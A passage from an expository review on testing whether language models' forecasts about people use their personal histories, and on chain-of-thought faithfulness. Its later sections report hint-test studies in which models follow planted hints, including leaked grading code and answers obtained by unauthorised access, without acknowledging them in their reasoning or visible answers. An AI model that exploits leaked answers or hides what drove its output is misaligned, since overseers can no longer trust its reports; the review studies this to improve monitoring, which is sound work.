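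These results come from small models, histories of six articles and mostly one task. On four other tasks, including product ratings and headline writing, a person's own history was about as good as a random one, so there was no effect to break down. Compression probably doesn't explain the main pattern, which also appeared when the language model was given the news histories as ordinary text, with no training. Accuracy was then 0.662 with the person's own history, 0.639 with a similar person's, 0.607 with none and 0.583 with a random one. But six articles contain far less about someone than years of messages, and a stronger model might use personal details that this one didn't. The study is much better evidence that swapping in a random person's history is misleading than that personal effects are absent.

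The results also can't identify the people who benefit, because each person had only about five test articles. The tenth of people with the largest measured effects accounted for 51% of the total, but the effect looked just as concentrated when the researchers simulated a population in which it was the same for everyone. The concentration therefore doesn't show that personalization works only for a minority.

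### Studies that report a personal effect

Other researchers have found clearer signs of specificity, with controls that match content to very different degrees.

For *Before You Say It* (2026), Samaradivakara, Danry and colleagues collected more than 1,000 hours of conversation from 14 people wearing smartwatches. A model extracted rules from each person's conversations, for example that someone deflects when an authority figure challenges them but not when a peer does. It then used the rules to predict the purpose of the person's next remark, and GPT-5 graded the predictions from 0 to 1. The average grade was 0.597 with the person's own rules, 0.460 with those of another, randomly assigned participant and 0.463 with no history.

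The system uses a rule only when the current situation fits it, and otherwise predicts without one. One participant's conversations included tutoring students, and another's included planning video games with friends, so rules from the first would seldom apply to the second. If donors' rules hardly ever applied, that would explain why the grade with them was close to the grade without a history. The result would be much better evidence of specificity if donors' rules often applied but didn't help. Samaradivakara and colleagues don't report how often donors' rules applied. Comparing only the remarks for which they did would help to show whether the effect is specific to the person.

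Topic is less of a problem in a test with short profiles, because every profile covers the same headings. *UXBench Pro* (Hong, Lei and colleagues, 2026) described chatbot users by seven characteristics, such as age group, region, the price of their phone and how often they give feedback. An evaluator model judged whether a user would prefer an answer written with the profile or one written without it. It chose the answer written without the profile 62.5% of the time when it couldn't see the profile, and 54.8% of the time when it could. Scrambling the profile removed 57% of this shift, so the remaining 43% didn't depend on having the right profile. The share that did depend on it was 66% for users who often gave both positive and negative feedback, and 34% for those who almost never gave any.

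Hong and colleagues also compared the evaluator's judgments with users' real choices. An empty profile changed the evaluator's accuracy by 0.1 points, while reversing all seven characteristics changed it by 7.26. So the evaluator responded to the profile's contents, not just its presence. But everyone with the same seven characteristics has the same profile, so these tests can't distinguish a personal effect from a stereotype.

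*PRIME* (Zhang, Beauchamp and Wang, 2025) used a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and mark the replies that change their mind. A model had to pick out such a reply. For each of 41 users, the researchers trained a separate set of additional model weights on the user's history and produced a written profile. They then replaced both with another user's. The model performed best on the 133 test posts with the user's own weights and profile. Surprisingly, performance fell most when the replacements came from a similar user, and partly recovered as the users became less similar.

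A mismatch of topics would instead cause the largest fall with the least similar donors. Zhang and colleagues suggest that two authors can write about the same subjects but find different replies persuasive, so the system confidently applies the wrong author's preferences, whereas with a dissimilar donor it falls back on general knowledge. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it directly. They measured similarity only from the authors' posts, and the most similar of 40 other authors may not be very similar. Swapping the trained weights changes the model as well as the history, and because each author needs their own training, the experiment provides no evidence about new people. Even with a dissimilar author's profile, the system did better than the model without personalization, so not all of its advantage was specific to the author. The researchers attribute this gain to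 the system's reasoning.

*Less Is Personal* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) has the most careful matching of these four studies. Its system selects records from a person's history and gives them to an unchanged language model, Qwen3.5-9B. Each record contains a situation and the person's response, such as a film description and the tag they chose for it. The researchers replaced records with other people's. They matched the replacements on the task, the situation, relevance to the current question, length and, where available, date, but not on the response.

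They then measured how much the records raised the average log-probability of each word or word fragment in the correct answer, compared with having no history:

| Records supplied | Gain over no history |
|---|---|
| The person's own | 0.041 |
| Other people's, matched on the situation | 0.024 |
| The person's own, with responses shuffled between situations | 0.018 |
| A random person's | 0.012 |
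| Another person's whole profile | 0.005 |

88% of the gain would count as personal under the whole-profile swap, but only 41% would under the matched comparison. The other 59% came from records that were useful regardless of whose they were. Shuffling the person's own responses across situations reduced the gain below the level achieved with matched strangers' records, so the gain depended partly on which response went with which situation.

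Even the 41% is probably too high for a typical record. The system had learned to select records partly for their advantage over matched replacements, so the tested records were likely to be distinctive. The comparison also left out the 12.5% of records without three adequate matches. And it tested later choices by people whose earlier records were already in the data, not new people. Liu and colleagues describe the result as the effect of replacing records in one model, not as a causal effect of identity.

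### What to match and what to leave free

*Less Is Personal* and *Not Your Diary* disagree partly because the researchers matched different things. Romanova and colleagues matched the categories of past articles, the same kind of thing the system has to predict. This removes any advantage from a person's habit of choosing certain categories. Liu and colleagues matched only what was known before a person responded, so a habitual response could still count as personal.

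A tester can reasonably match donors to Maya on topics alone or also on what they said about those topics, but the two comparisons answer different questions. If the donors have, like Maya, written about their mother, their team and rent, the comparison shows whether it matters what Maya in particular wrote about these topics. If they must also have said the same things about them, the forecasts should hardly differ, and a small difference wouldn't show that the model had ignored Maya's messages. For a forecast about a person's choices, it is usually more informative to match the situations and let the responses vary. The tester must also choose the donors without looking at what the person eventually did.

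A convincing test would try several donors for each person and more than one measure of similarity. When Romanova and colleagues rebuilt their composites with a different measure, the advantage of a person's own history rose from 1.2 to 1.7 points. A study should include this variation in its reported uncertainty and also report the share of people who have no good match, since they may be the most distinctive.

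The test also needs people who weren't in the model's training data, and a strong comparison model trained to predict without histories. Such people are easier to find if the histories are private messages, as long as the developers haven't trained the model on them.

Researchers should also check whether a swapped history stops the model from giving a valid answer. When Romanova and colleagues had a model predict product ratings from histories supplied as text, the average error was 1.03 stars with the person's own history and 1.57 with a random one. Most of the difference came from answers that weren't valid ratings. Among valid answers, the error was between 0.67 and 0.72 whichever history the model had.

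For Maya, a tester could find 19 people who had a similar job offer and wrote about the same topics, and average 25 forecasts made with each person's history. If the averages for the other 19 histories range from 0.13 to 0.27, Maya's 0.18 is unremarkable, and the 0.02 from the original comparison means very little. If all 19 are higher than 0.18, that would be some evidence that the effect is specific to Maya, because her average would be the lowest of the 20 only one time in 20 if it made no difference whose history the model had.

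## Why using the evidence may not improve the prediction

Deleting Maya's message about rent changes the model's forecast by 0.11, so the model uses the message. That doesn't show that her messages improve the forecast. The model put the chance that she takes the job at 0.30 without her history and 0.18 with it. The second forecast will be better if she turns the job down and worse if she takes it.

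*Predictive gain* is the improvement in accuracy, over many people, from supplying the evidence compared with a good predictor that lacks it. To measure it, a tester makes two forecasts for each person, one with the evidence and one without, ideally from a predictor trained that way, and scores both after learning the outcome:

gain = average over people of (error without the evidence − error with it)

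Some people are much harder to predict than others, and subtracting within each person removes much of that variation from the comparison.

For a yes-or-no outcome, a common measure of error is (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the forecast probability and *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose that a share *q* of people in the same position will say yes. If everyone in the group gets the forecast *p*, the expected squared error is

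*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The first term on the right is the penalty for giving the wrong probability. The second remains even when *p* equals *q*, because a forecaster who knows that 40% of a group will do something still doesn't know which 40%.

A change in the forecast therefore reduces the expected error only if the new forecast is closer to *q*. Moving from 0.30 to 0.18 reduces the expected error if fewer than 24% of people in Maya's position take the job, and increases it if more than 24% do. The evidence has the same causal effect on the forecast, 0.12, in both cases.

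Gains of this size are also hard to detect. Even if 0.18 is exactly right for everyone in the group, the expected gain is only 0.12², or 0.0144. For any one person, the error either falls by 0.058 or rises by 0.182. A tester would need about 160 people for the expected gain to be twice its standard error.

### Promises in a cooperation game

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Words or Deeds?*, measured how forecasts change when a model learns what people say they will do. The data came from a game that 42 participants from a Chinese university had played with AI agents. In each round, the participant and the agent could talk before each chose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperated, they got 2 points each, and if both defected, they got nothing. If only one defected, the defector got 3 points and the cooperator got none, so a participant could gain by promising to cooperate and then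 defecting. Each participant played six rounds with each of five agents, for 1,260 rounds in total. The agents were copies of GPT-4o instructed to display different personality traits.

Eight open models with 9 to 36 billion parameters then predicted the participants' decisions from their earlier decisions, the dialogue, or both. The researchers calculated each forecast from the probabilities that the model gave to the two possible answers. They disabled reasoning, so there were no reasoning traces.

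The forecasts covered the 1,008 rounds in the second to fifth games. In 646 of these, participants had said what they would do, and they nearly always said they would cooperate. The table shows how accuracy changed when the models saw the current round's dialogue as well as the earlier decisions in that game.

| Rounds with an announcement | Number | Accuracy without the dialogue | Accuracy with the dialogue |
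|---|---|---|---|
| Participant kept their word | 470 | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| Participant broke their word | 176 | 0.65 | 0.17 |
| All | 646 | 0.73 | 0.74 |

The dialogue changed the models' predictions, though the bottom row alone doesn't show this. With the dialogue, the models made about 90 more correct predictions in the first group and about 85 fewer in the second. The share of predictions that matched the announcement rose from about 65% to 92%. A predictor that believed every announcement would have been right in 470 of the 646 rounds, or 73%.

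This split doesn't prove that the models trusted announcements too much. Any forecaster who gives announcements some weight will do better when people keep their word and worse when they don't, and nobody knows in advance which will happen. Zhang and colleagues therefore also grouped the rounds by whether the participant had made the announced choice earlier in the game, which a forecaster can know in advance. In 53 rounds, involving 20 participants, they had not. For example, someone who had defected in every round so far might now promise to cooperate.

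Participants kept their word in 40% of these rounds. The average forecast that they would do so was 0.13 without the dialogue and 0.69 with it. The expected squared errors are:

- without the dialogue: (0.13 − 0.40)² + 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.073 + 0.240 = 0.313
- with the dialogue: (0.69 − 0.40)² + 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.084 + 0.240 = 0.324

The dialogue moved the forecast in the right direction but about twice as far as it should have, so the error rose slightly. A forecast of 0.40 would have reduced the error to 0.240.

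This calculation treats each average as a constant forecast for all 53 rounds. The real forecasts varied, and if they were higher for the promises that participants kept, the real error was lower. The observed rate is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from 25% to 58%. The dialogue would have made the forecasts much worse if the true rate were 25%, and much better if it were 58%. The evidence that the models overshot is stronger, because 0.69 is above the whole interval. They also overshot when participants announced a choice they had made before, raising their forecasts from 0.65 to 0.90 when participants kept their word 73% of the time.

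In another test, the researchers took rounds without an announcement and inserted a sentence in which the participant announced a decision. Accuracy rose from 0.75 to 0.98 when the sentence matched what the participant later did, and fell to 0.08 when it didn't. The inserted sentence would rank very high on a test of causal use in both cases.

The overweighting could largely be corrected. When the models also received a list of what the participant had announced and then done in each earlier round, the average forecast for the 53 rounds fell from 0.69 to 0.40, the same as the observed rate. Adding the earlier dialogue instead of the list lowered the average only to 0.60, although the dialogue and the record of decisions together contained the same information. The models apparently had trouble connecting the two. The list relied on labels from human coders, so an automatic version might work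 less well. Models that reason before answering might make the connection without a list, but the study didn't test this.

Maya's message that she won't leave her mother is also a statement about a future choice. If she has written the same thing before and then moved anyway, a good forecaster would give the message less weight.

### Information the forecaster already has

Informative evidence can add nothing to what a forecaster knows from other sources. Zhang and colleagues also measured how often the models rated cooperation as more likely in a randomly chosen round where the participant cooperated than in one where they defected. Guessing would score 0.50. The models scored 0.70 from the dialogue alone, 0.80 from the record of decisions alone, and 0.79 from both. The dialogue contained information about what participants would do, but the record seems to have covered most of it.

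Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, tested whether personal profiles help predict how a conversation changes someone's beliefs. They had 1,035 people in the United States and Britain ask an AI assistant for everyday advice, such as whether to start investing. In some conversations, the assistant had a hidden aim, such as getting the person to spend money. Before and after the conversation, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a related statement.

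Four models then predicted the second rating from the conversation, the statement and the first rating. They did this with and without a profile of the participant's demographics and scores on the Big Five, a standard set of personality traits. The correlations in the table are between the predicted and actual changes in rating.

| Model | Correlation without profile | Correlation with profile | Average error without profile | Average error with profile |
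|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.460 | 0.453 | 14.33 | 14.30 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.409 | 0.410 | 15.87 | 15.62 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.436 | 0.430 | 16.55 | 15.89 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.384 | 0.424 | 15.64 | 15.25 |

The profiles raised the correlation for DeepSeek but hardly changed it for the other three models. The average error fell slightly for all four, including Llama, although the researchers describe Llama's results with profiles as slightly worse on every measure.

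All these gains are small. A likely reason is that age and extraversion added little to what the models already had, which included each person's earlier beliefs and what they said in the conversation. The models were also not very good at the task. Participants' ratings changed by just under 16 points on average, so predicting no change for anyone would have given about the same average error as three of the four models.

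### Digital twins

In this research, a *digital twin* is a language model that answers questions as a particular person would, based on extensive information about that person. Twins are a good test of predictive gain because they often receive far more evidence than a short profile contains.

The largest test so far is by Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They created a digital twin of each person by giving GPT-4.1 that person's answers to more than 500 questions, including personality scales, cognitive tests and economic choices. They then ran 19 new studies with the same people and their twins, measuring 164 outcomes such as attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share an article. Accuracy here means how close the twins' answers were to the people's, and the correlations between the two sets of answers are calculated across people for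 each outcome.

| What the model received | Accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions, including 14 about demographics | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Only the 14 demographic answers | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |

Adding hundreds of answers beyond demographics raised the twins' accuracy by 0.002, which could easily be chance. But it also improved the correlation, so the predictions reflected differences between people better without getting closer to their actual answers.

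The models used the histories. Their predictions changed by an average of 17.5% of the scale when they were given a full history instead of no personal information, but the average error fell only from 26.6% to 25.2%. Some of the change was random, because the models' answers varied between runs. Most of the rest must have been in the wrong direction, too large, or in the right direction for some people and the wrong one for others.

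Earlier results for twins look better, partly because of how researchers measured accuracy. Peng and colleagues describe a study that built twins of over 1,000 people from two-hour interviews. On the General Social Survey, the twins predicted people's answers 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers when asked again. Another project, based on the same 500 questions as the later studies, reported 88%. Such a ratio doesn't measure how much personal information improves the prediction, because a model given no information about the person can also score well. In the 19 new studies, the model without any personal information was 98% as accurate as the full twins.

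*Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, which tested personality predictions for 125 Facebook users, shows how much the measured benefit of using people's posts depends on the baseline. When Llama 3.1 8B answered the whole questionnaire at once, the posts reduced its average error on agreeableness from 1.33 to 0.68 points on a five-point scale. Most of this improvement probably came from correcting poor default answers. Gemma 7B had an error of 0.49 on openness with the posts and 0.47 without them. The posts reduced GPT-4's error on the same trait from 0.58 to 0.50, a more believable gain.

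The study's main population baseline is a random draw from the distribution of scores in a large earlier sample. If scores follow a normal distribution, the average error of a random draw is about 41% larger than the average error of predicting the mean for everyone. A model could therefore beat this baseline comfortably by giving everyone the same score near the mean.

Some results for twins are encouraging. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports on twins built from a long-running survey of German households. Both accuracy and the correlation across people rose as the model received more of a person's earlier answers, though the improvement tapered off. The best accuracy was 0.788, and the correlation was about three times what previous work found with the 500-question data. Supplying the earlier answers themselves worked better than a summary of them. Letting the models reason first raised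 the correlation slightly but left accuracy about the same.

The two sets of results are hard to compare directly because the German test questions came from the same survey as the histories, while Peng and colleagues mostly asked about new situations. In the German data, a past answer may often have been close to the answer the model had to predict. A person's history may therefore help more with questions like those they have already answered.

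### Ignored and misused evidence

A model can also fail to improve because it overlooks or misunderstands the relevant evidence. Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguished these two failures in CL-bench, a test of how well models learn from unfamiliar material. Experts wrote or assembled 500 contexts, such as the laws of an invented country, and 1,899 tasks that depend on them. The one model checked without the contexts solved less than 1% of the tasks. With the contexts, GPT-5.1 solved 23.7%, the highest share among ten models from late 2025.

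The models ignored relevant parts of the context in 55% to 66% of their failures and misused it in 60% to 66%, and some answers did both. Stronger models tended to ignore the context less, but they misused it about as often as weaker ones. These percentages don't apply to forecasts about people, because the tasks weren't about predicting people and newer models may do better.

The distinction carries over, and a deletion test can help draw it, because deleting a misread message should change the forecast and may improve it. A tester who knows only that the evidence didn't improve the forecast can't tell which of these problems to fix.

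In the cooperation game, the models were given everything the agents had said and done but made little use of it. Participants cooperated with the agreeable agent in 70.6% of rounds and with the extraverted one in 54.5%, but the average forecasts were 64.5% and 63.1%. Averaged over all five agents, the forecasts were almost exactly right because the errors cancelled out.

A model that misreads a person's history often treats a single event as a lasting trait. Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, had a model extract facts about users from chat logs and asked people to check them. They used GPT-5.4 to sort 1,225 doubtful cases. In 53.9% of these, the model had generalised too far, for example by concluding from one request for a translation that the user was learning French. In another 16.1%, it had confused the task with the person, for example by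 taking a fictional cover letter as a description of the user's career.

Models also tried to use too many of the facts they had extracted. When asked which facts should affect the reply to a new request, each human annotator picked about 20%, while the models picked 40% to 60%. Overweighting irrelevant facts could move a forecast's probability for no good reason.

In the last part of the study, five models wrote replies using only the facts that most annotators had judged relevant. Annotators compared each reply with a generic one and rated 54.6% of the personalized replies as no better. Model judges gave the personalized replies higher ratings than people did, and several open models favoured replies that mentioned a fact about the user. Human ratings hardly depended on such mentions. A developer who relied on those judges could therefore think a reply was better just because it mentioned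 the evidence.

The 54.6% includes ties, so it doesn't mean personalization made most replies worse. The three annotators were judging replies meant for someone else, and they agreed only modestly. They could recognise an awkward or presumptuous reply, but the actual users might have valued details the annotators didn't.

Even accurate information about a person can make some results worse. *PREFDISCO* (Li, Bose and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 21 models answered questions for simulated users with different preferences, such as how much technical language they wanted. The models could first ask the user up to five questions. In 61 of 210 combinations of model and task (29.0%), their answers fitted the user's preferences less well than answers written without trying to personalize. The models asked only about 1.5 questions on average, so many probably acted on too little information.

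The models gave correct answers 65.2% of the time without personalization and 61.8% of the time when they received the user's full preferences at the start, so poor questions weren't the only cause of the drop. Some preferences may have ruled out the method a model would normally use to solve a problem. The users were simulated and models scored how well the answers fitted them, so the study is weak evidence about real people. But it does show that a tester has to specify which outcome the evidence is supposed to improve.

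### Noise

A longer history gives a model more details that can affect the forecast without being related to the outcome. Suppose that such details shift forecasts up or down at random with variance *v*. The expected squared error becomes

(*p* − *q*)² + *v* + *q*(1 − *q*),

where *p* is now the average forecast. If the shifts have a standard deviation of 0.04, they add 0.0016 to the error, which is about a ninth of the gain in Maya's example. If the standard deviation is 0.12, they cancel the gain completely.

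Part of this noise comes from the model's random choice of words. When Peng and colleagues set the model to choose its most likely words, the average correlation rose from 0.197 to 0.232. Removing irrelevant messages might reduce the rest of the noise, if the tester or the model can identify them.

### When a person's past choices help

The clearest gain in this group of studies came from evidence that closely resembled the choice to be predicted. In *DRACULA*, Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026) studied 19 computer scientists who used an AI system that writes research reports. Before writing, the system proposed changes such as adding a section on datasets, and the user chose which to accept. The researchers collected 8,103 of these decisions over five weeks and had GPT-5 predict some of the later ones. They scored GPT-5 by averaging its F1 scores for accepted and rejected proposals.

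| What GPT-5 received | Score |
|---|---|
| The user's own past choices | 0.683 |
| Rules that a model inferred from the user's past choices | 0.631 |
| Past choices by all users | 0.614 |
| Rules that the user wrote about their preferences | 0.603 |
| The same number of past choices as in the first row, but from all users | 0.600 |
| The user's own past choices and research papers they had picked | 0.582 |
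| Nothing (random guesses) | 0.497 |

Each score has a standard error of about 0.02. The 0.083 difference in score between using a user's own choices and using the same number of pooled choices suggests that the evidence was useful and fairly specific to the person. The models in the cooperation game also did best with a record of what people had done. Research papers also contain information about a person, but adding them removed all of the gain. The papers may have distracted the model or led it to assume that every report should relate to the user's research.

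The histories also helped the system make better proposals. In a follow-up, users accepted 85.7% of the proposals based on their past choices and 81.7% of the generic ones. The improvement was modest, partly because the generic proposals were already popular.

### How predictable people are

Some of the remaining error comes from people's own inconsistency. Eighteen of the users in Balepur and colleagues' study looked again at four of their old requests five months later and chose which proposals they would accept. Their new choices predicted their old ones with a score of 0.672, while GPT-5 scored 0.664 on the same requests.

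GPT-5 hadn't necessarily reached the limit of what anyone could predict, because a person's consistency isn't a strict upper limit. Suppose someone accepts a certain kind of proposal 80% of the time, at random. Two of their decisions will match 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), but a forecaster who always predicts "accept" will be right 80% of the time. Users also varied widely around the average. One user's new choices predicted their old ones with a score of 0.945 and another's with 0.434, and GPT-5 did worse than it could have on some of the most consistent people.

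Some changes of mind had reasons that a forecaster could learn. One user first accepted a proposal to begin with definitions because it suited the report's audience, but later rejected it because they already knew the terms. If the model had known who would read the report, it might have predicted both choices. This kind of evidence reduces the second term in the formula for squared error by separating people who are likely to say yes from those who aren't. If half of a group has a 70% chance of saying yes and the other half has a 10% chance, being able to tell the halves apart lowers a forecaster's minimum expected squared error from 0.24 to 0.15.

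Predictability also depends on the question. Jia and Sharma (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, gave models the background and earlier answers of people in a long-running Dutch survey and compared the predictions with the same people's later answers. The histories made the overall distribution of answers more realistic, but the accuracy of predictions for individuals remained limited. Accuracy depended more on how people's answers were distributed than on the choice of model. The models did best on questions that most people answered alike and worst on subjective questions and unusual answers. Personal evidence has the most room to help where the models did worst, because a base rate already works well on questions that most people answer alike.

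### Reasons that help to predict

Some systems have a model write a reason for each of a person's past replies, then use the replies and reasons as evidence to predict what the person will say next. If the model writes the reason after seeing the reply, it may produce one that fits but doesn't explain much. For example, "I was thirsty" fits ordering orange juice, but it fits ordering water just as well, so it is less useful for predicting the next order than "I like orange juice."

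*Recon* (Zhu, Miroyan and colleagues, 2026) selects reasons by this kind of usefulness. A model writes four possible reasons for a past reply. In a separate step, the system tries to reconstruct the reply from the conversation and one reason at a time, without using the original. It keeps the reason that leads to the closest reconstruction and uses it in later predictions.

The researchers tested this on eight people, including Supreme Court justices and British prime ministers. A model judge rated predictions made with the selected reasons better than those made with ordinary after-the-fact reasons in 54.7% of cases, excluding ties. With a judge from a different model family, the figure was 52.1%. Training a small model to write more useful reasons raised the figure to as much as 70.0%, but only in tests on the prime ministers.

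There is some evidence that the selected reasons were specific to a person. For the justices, the selected reasons won 61.3% of comparisons when they came from the right person's history and 49.0% when they came from someone else's. Every comparison was with other written reasons, so these results don't show how much better the predictions were than predictions made without reasons.

Zhu and colleagues do not claim that their method recovers what the person was thinking. The method also scores reasons written to fit a reply already given, so it can't show whether a trace written before a forecast describes how the model reached its number.

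## Whether the trace reports what drove the answer

Maya's trace is unfaithful in both possible ways. It includes the message about her mother, which made no detectable difference to the forecast, and leaves out the message about rent, which did affect it. A reader can't detect either fault from the trace alone.

Many researchers nevertheless treat traces, which they usually call *chains of thought* (CoT), as explanations. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that built chains of thought into a model or dataset also presented them as a way to interpret the model. Among the medical AI papers, 16 of 42 did so.

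### Planting a hint

To find out whether a trace leaves something out, a tester first has to know of something that influenced the answer. The *hint test* plants it:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question.
2. The tester adds a hint that points to a different option, such as a sentence saying that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A, and asks again.
3. The tester keeps only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option.
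4. A person or a program checks whether the trace acknowledges the hint.

The share of these cases in which the trace acknowledges the hint is the model's measured faithfulness.

The idea goes back to Turpin and colleagues (2023). According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they used features such as an expert's suggested answer, which shifted models' answers without appearing in the traces. *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, an essay critical of how people use this work, describes the design as comparing similar cases that differ in the biasing feature while the traces stay roughly the same. If the answer changes and the trace doesn't, the trace can't contain everything that determined the answer.

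In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues edited the trace instead of the question. They added mistakes to the trace or paraphrased it, then checked whether the model's answer changed. The models relied heavily on the trace for some tasks and mostly ignored it for others.

Chen and colleagues (2025) then ran the hint test on two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. Young reports that when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The traces that left out the hint were longer than those that acknowledged it, so a longer trace is not a sign of a more faithful one.

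Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions from MMLU and GPQA, two benchmarks of academic knowledge. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, the rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, almost twice the earlier figure.

*Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a replication by an automated research system at Redwood Research, covers thirty models, including several from 2026. Anthropic had written that such tests no longer worked because its newer models hardly used the hints. In the replication, every model still followed some of them. The newest GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints more often than most but rarely mentioned them. OpenAI and Google show only summaries of their models' reasoning, as Anthropic does for its newest models, so a low rate of mentioning hints could partly reflect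 what the summaries leave out.

All thirty models acknowledged wrong hints more often than right ones, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. Some of that gap arose because a model that first got a question wrong may get it right on a second try without the hint's help. The median gap was still 19 points after excluding questions that a model sometimes answered correctly unaided. Young describes a similar result by Cornish and Rogers, who found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

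This matters for forecasts about people because a person's messages are more like helpful hints than harmful ones. A model may comment on a wrong hint because the hint conflicts with the model's own reasoning. Maya's rent message fits the conclusion that she will decline, so nothing prompts the model to mention it.

### Who decides whether the trace acknowledged the hint

The figures of 39% and 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1 may differ because of how acknowledgment was measured rather than because of the model. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, used three methods to classify the same traces from 10,276 cases in which a hint had changed the answer. A search for 38 word patterns, such as "the professor suggested", found an acknowledgment of the hint in 74.4% of the traces. Adding a panel of three language models to judge the remaining traces raised the figure to 82.6%.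 When Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the hint served as a reason for the answer, the figure was 69.7%.

The disagreement depended heavily on the kind of hint. Kappa, the chance-corrected measure of agreement, is between the last two methods.

| Hint | Word search and panel | Claude Sonnet 4 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone's opinion about the answer | 97.3% | 53.9% | 0.06 |
| An earlier answer attributed to the model | 68.6% | 35.5% | 0.11 |
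| An answer in the question's metadata | 60.4% | 69.9% | 0.36 |
| An answer from unauthorised access | 88.4% | 79.4% | 0.35 |
| Leaked grading code | 80.6% | 77.7% | 0.42 |

For opinions, 883 traces passed the first method and failed the second, while only two failed the first and passed the second. In these traces, the model often mentioned the professor but argued for the professor's option on other grounds. The model rankings also depended on the method. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 by one method and seventh by the other.

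Young doesn't claim that any of the three methods is correct. But the stricter question is closer to trace faithfulness, because the hint had changed the answer in these cases. If a trace mentions the professor only in passing and presents other considerations as decisive, it misstates the professor's role. Likewise, if Maya's trace described her rent as a minor worry, a word search would find the rent, but the trace would still mislead the reader.

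In one example from the Redwood replication, even two careful judges could disagree about whether the trace was faithful. DeepSeek-R1 had to choose the next step for a mentally competent 87-year-old patient who was refusing insulin, and leaked grading code indicated that the answer was a court-appointed guardian. In its trace, the model argued at length for respecting the refusal. It returned to the code several times and considered following it, but concluded that the refusal should stand. It then chose the guardian, citing the patient's isolation and the high stakes in its visible response without mentioning the code. Claude Opus 4.8 judged the reasoning faithful because it discussed the code and the answer evidently depended on it. The older Claude 3 Opus judged it unfaithful because the reasoning opposed using the code. When Claude 3 Opus judged all of DeepSeek-R1's traces, the result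 was close to the figure Chen and colleagues had published.

Readers who see only the final answer may learn even less. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) searched traces and visible answers separately for words related to the hint. In 55.4% of 10,506 cases, such words appeared in the trace but not in the answer, and in 11.8% they appeared in neither. The first figure is probably too high, because the search terms included "consistent", "source" and "pattern", which a long trace about a science question could easily contain for other reasons. The gap is still a good reason to keep the full trace of a forecast and not only the explanation shown to the user.

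### Unfaithful or incomplete

A language model runs many computations in parallel, so a trace written in sentences has to leave some out. An omission therefore isn't necessarily a misreport. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint tests confuse unfaithfulness with incompleteness.

One study tested three small models and found that at least 80% of their traces were unfaithful by the hint test. It then applied other tests to those traces. One replaced the whole trace with three dots and checked whether the answer changed. Another trained the model to forget one step of the trace at a time and checked whether the answer it gave without a trace changed. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the traces that this last test could examine contained a step that changed the answer when forgotten. These results show that a trace can leave out the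 hint and still contain steps that matter to the answer. They don't overturn the hint test, because such a trace can still omit the main influence on the answer.

Zaman and Srivastava also asked whether models would mention the hint if they had more chances. Suppose that *n* sampled traces lead to the hinted answer and *c* of them mention the hint. The probability that at least one of *k* randomly chosen traces mentions it is

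faithful@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) ÷ C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. For Gemma-3-4B with the professor hint, this rose to almost 0.9 with 16 traces. The other two models stayed below 0.5. For hints in metadata or in a visual pattern, extra traces made hardly any difference.

The researchers take the rise as a sign that the traces are incomplete rather than unfaithful, because they think unfaithfulness would keep the line flat. But the measure rises as traces are added whenever the chance of a mention is above zero. A model that mentions the hint in one trace out of eight would score 0.88 with 16 traces, and someone who reads a single trace would still miss the hint seven times out of eight. The result is more useful as practical advice to read every available trace. If a tester has 25 traces for Maya's forecast, a later one may mention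 rent even if the first doesn't.

An influence can also act through the trace without being mentioned in it. Zaman and Srivastava found that hints changed answers partly by changing the reasoning, even in traces that never mentioned them. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* describes how hidden information can nudge a model's choices during reasoning that still sounds plausible. Maya's rent message might lead the model to give more weight to her attachment to her mother. Every sentence of the trace could then contribute to the forecast, and the reader would still not learn that the rent message had affected it.

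### Comparing effects with mentions

Hint tests detect only omissions. A trace can also mention something that didn't affect the answer, and detecting that requires measuring the effect of everything the trace might mention. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) measures these effects for *concepts*, which are pieces of information in a question, such as a patient's symptoms or a job candidate's age.

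For each concept, another language model rewrites the question so that the concept has a different value or is missing, while the rest stays the same. The *causal effect* of a concept is the average of

D(answers to the rewritten question ‖ answers to the original question)

over the rewritten versions. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. The *explanation-implied effect* is the share of the model's explanations that present the concept as an influence. *Faithfulness* on the question is the correlation between these two numbers across its concepts.

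Here is a simplified version for Maya, with invented figures for 25 traces. With no message deleted, the forecast is 0.18.

| Deleted message | Forecast | Causal effect | Traces that name the message as a reason |
|---|---|---|---|
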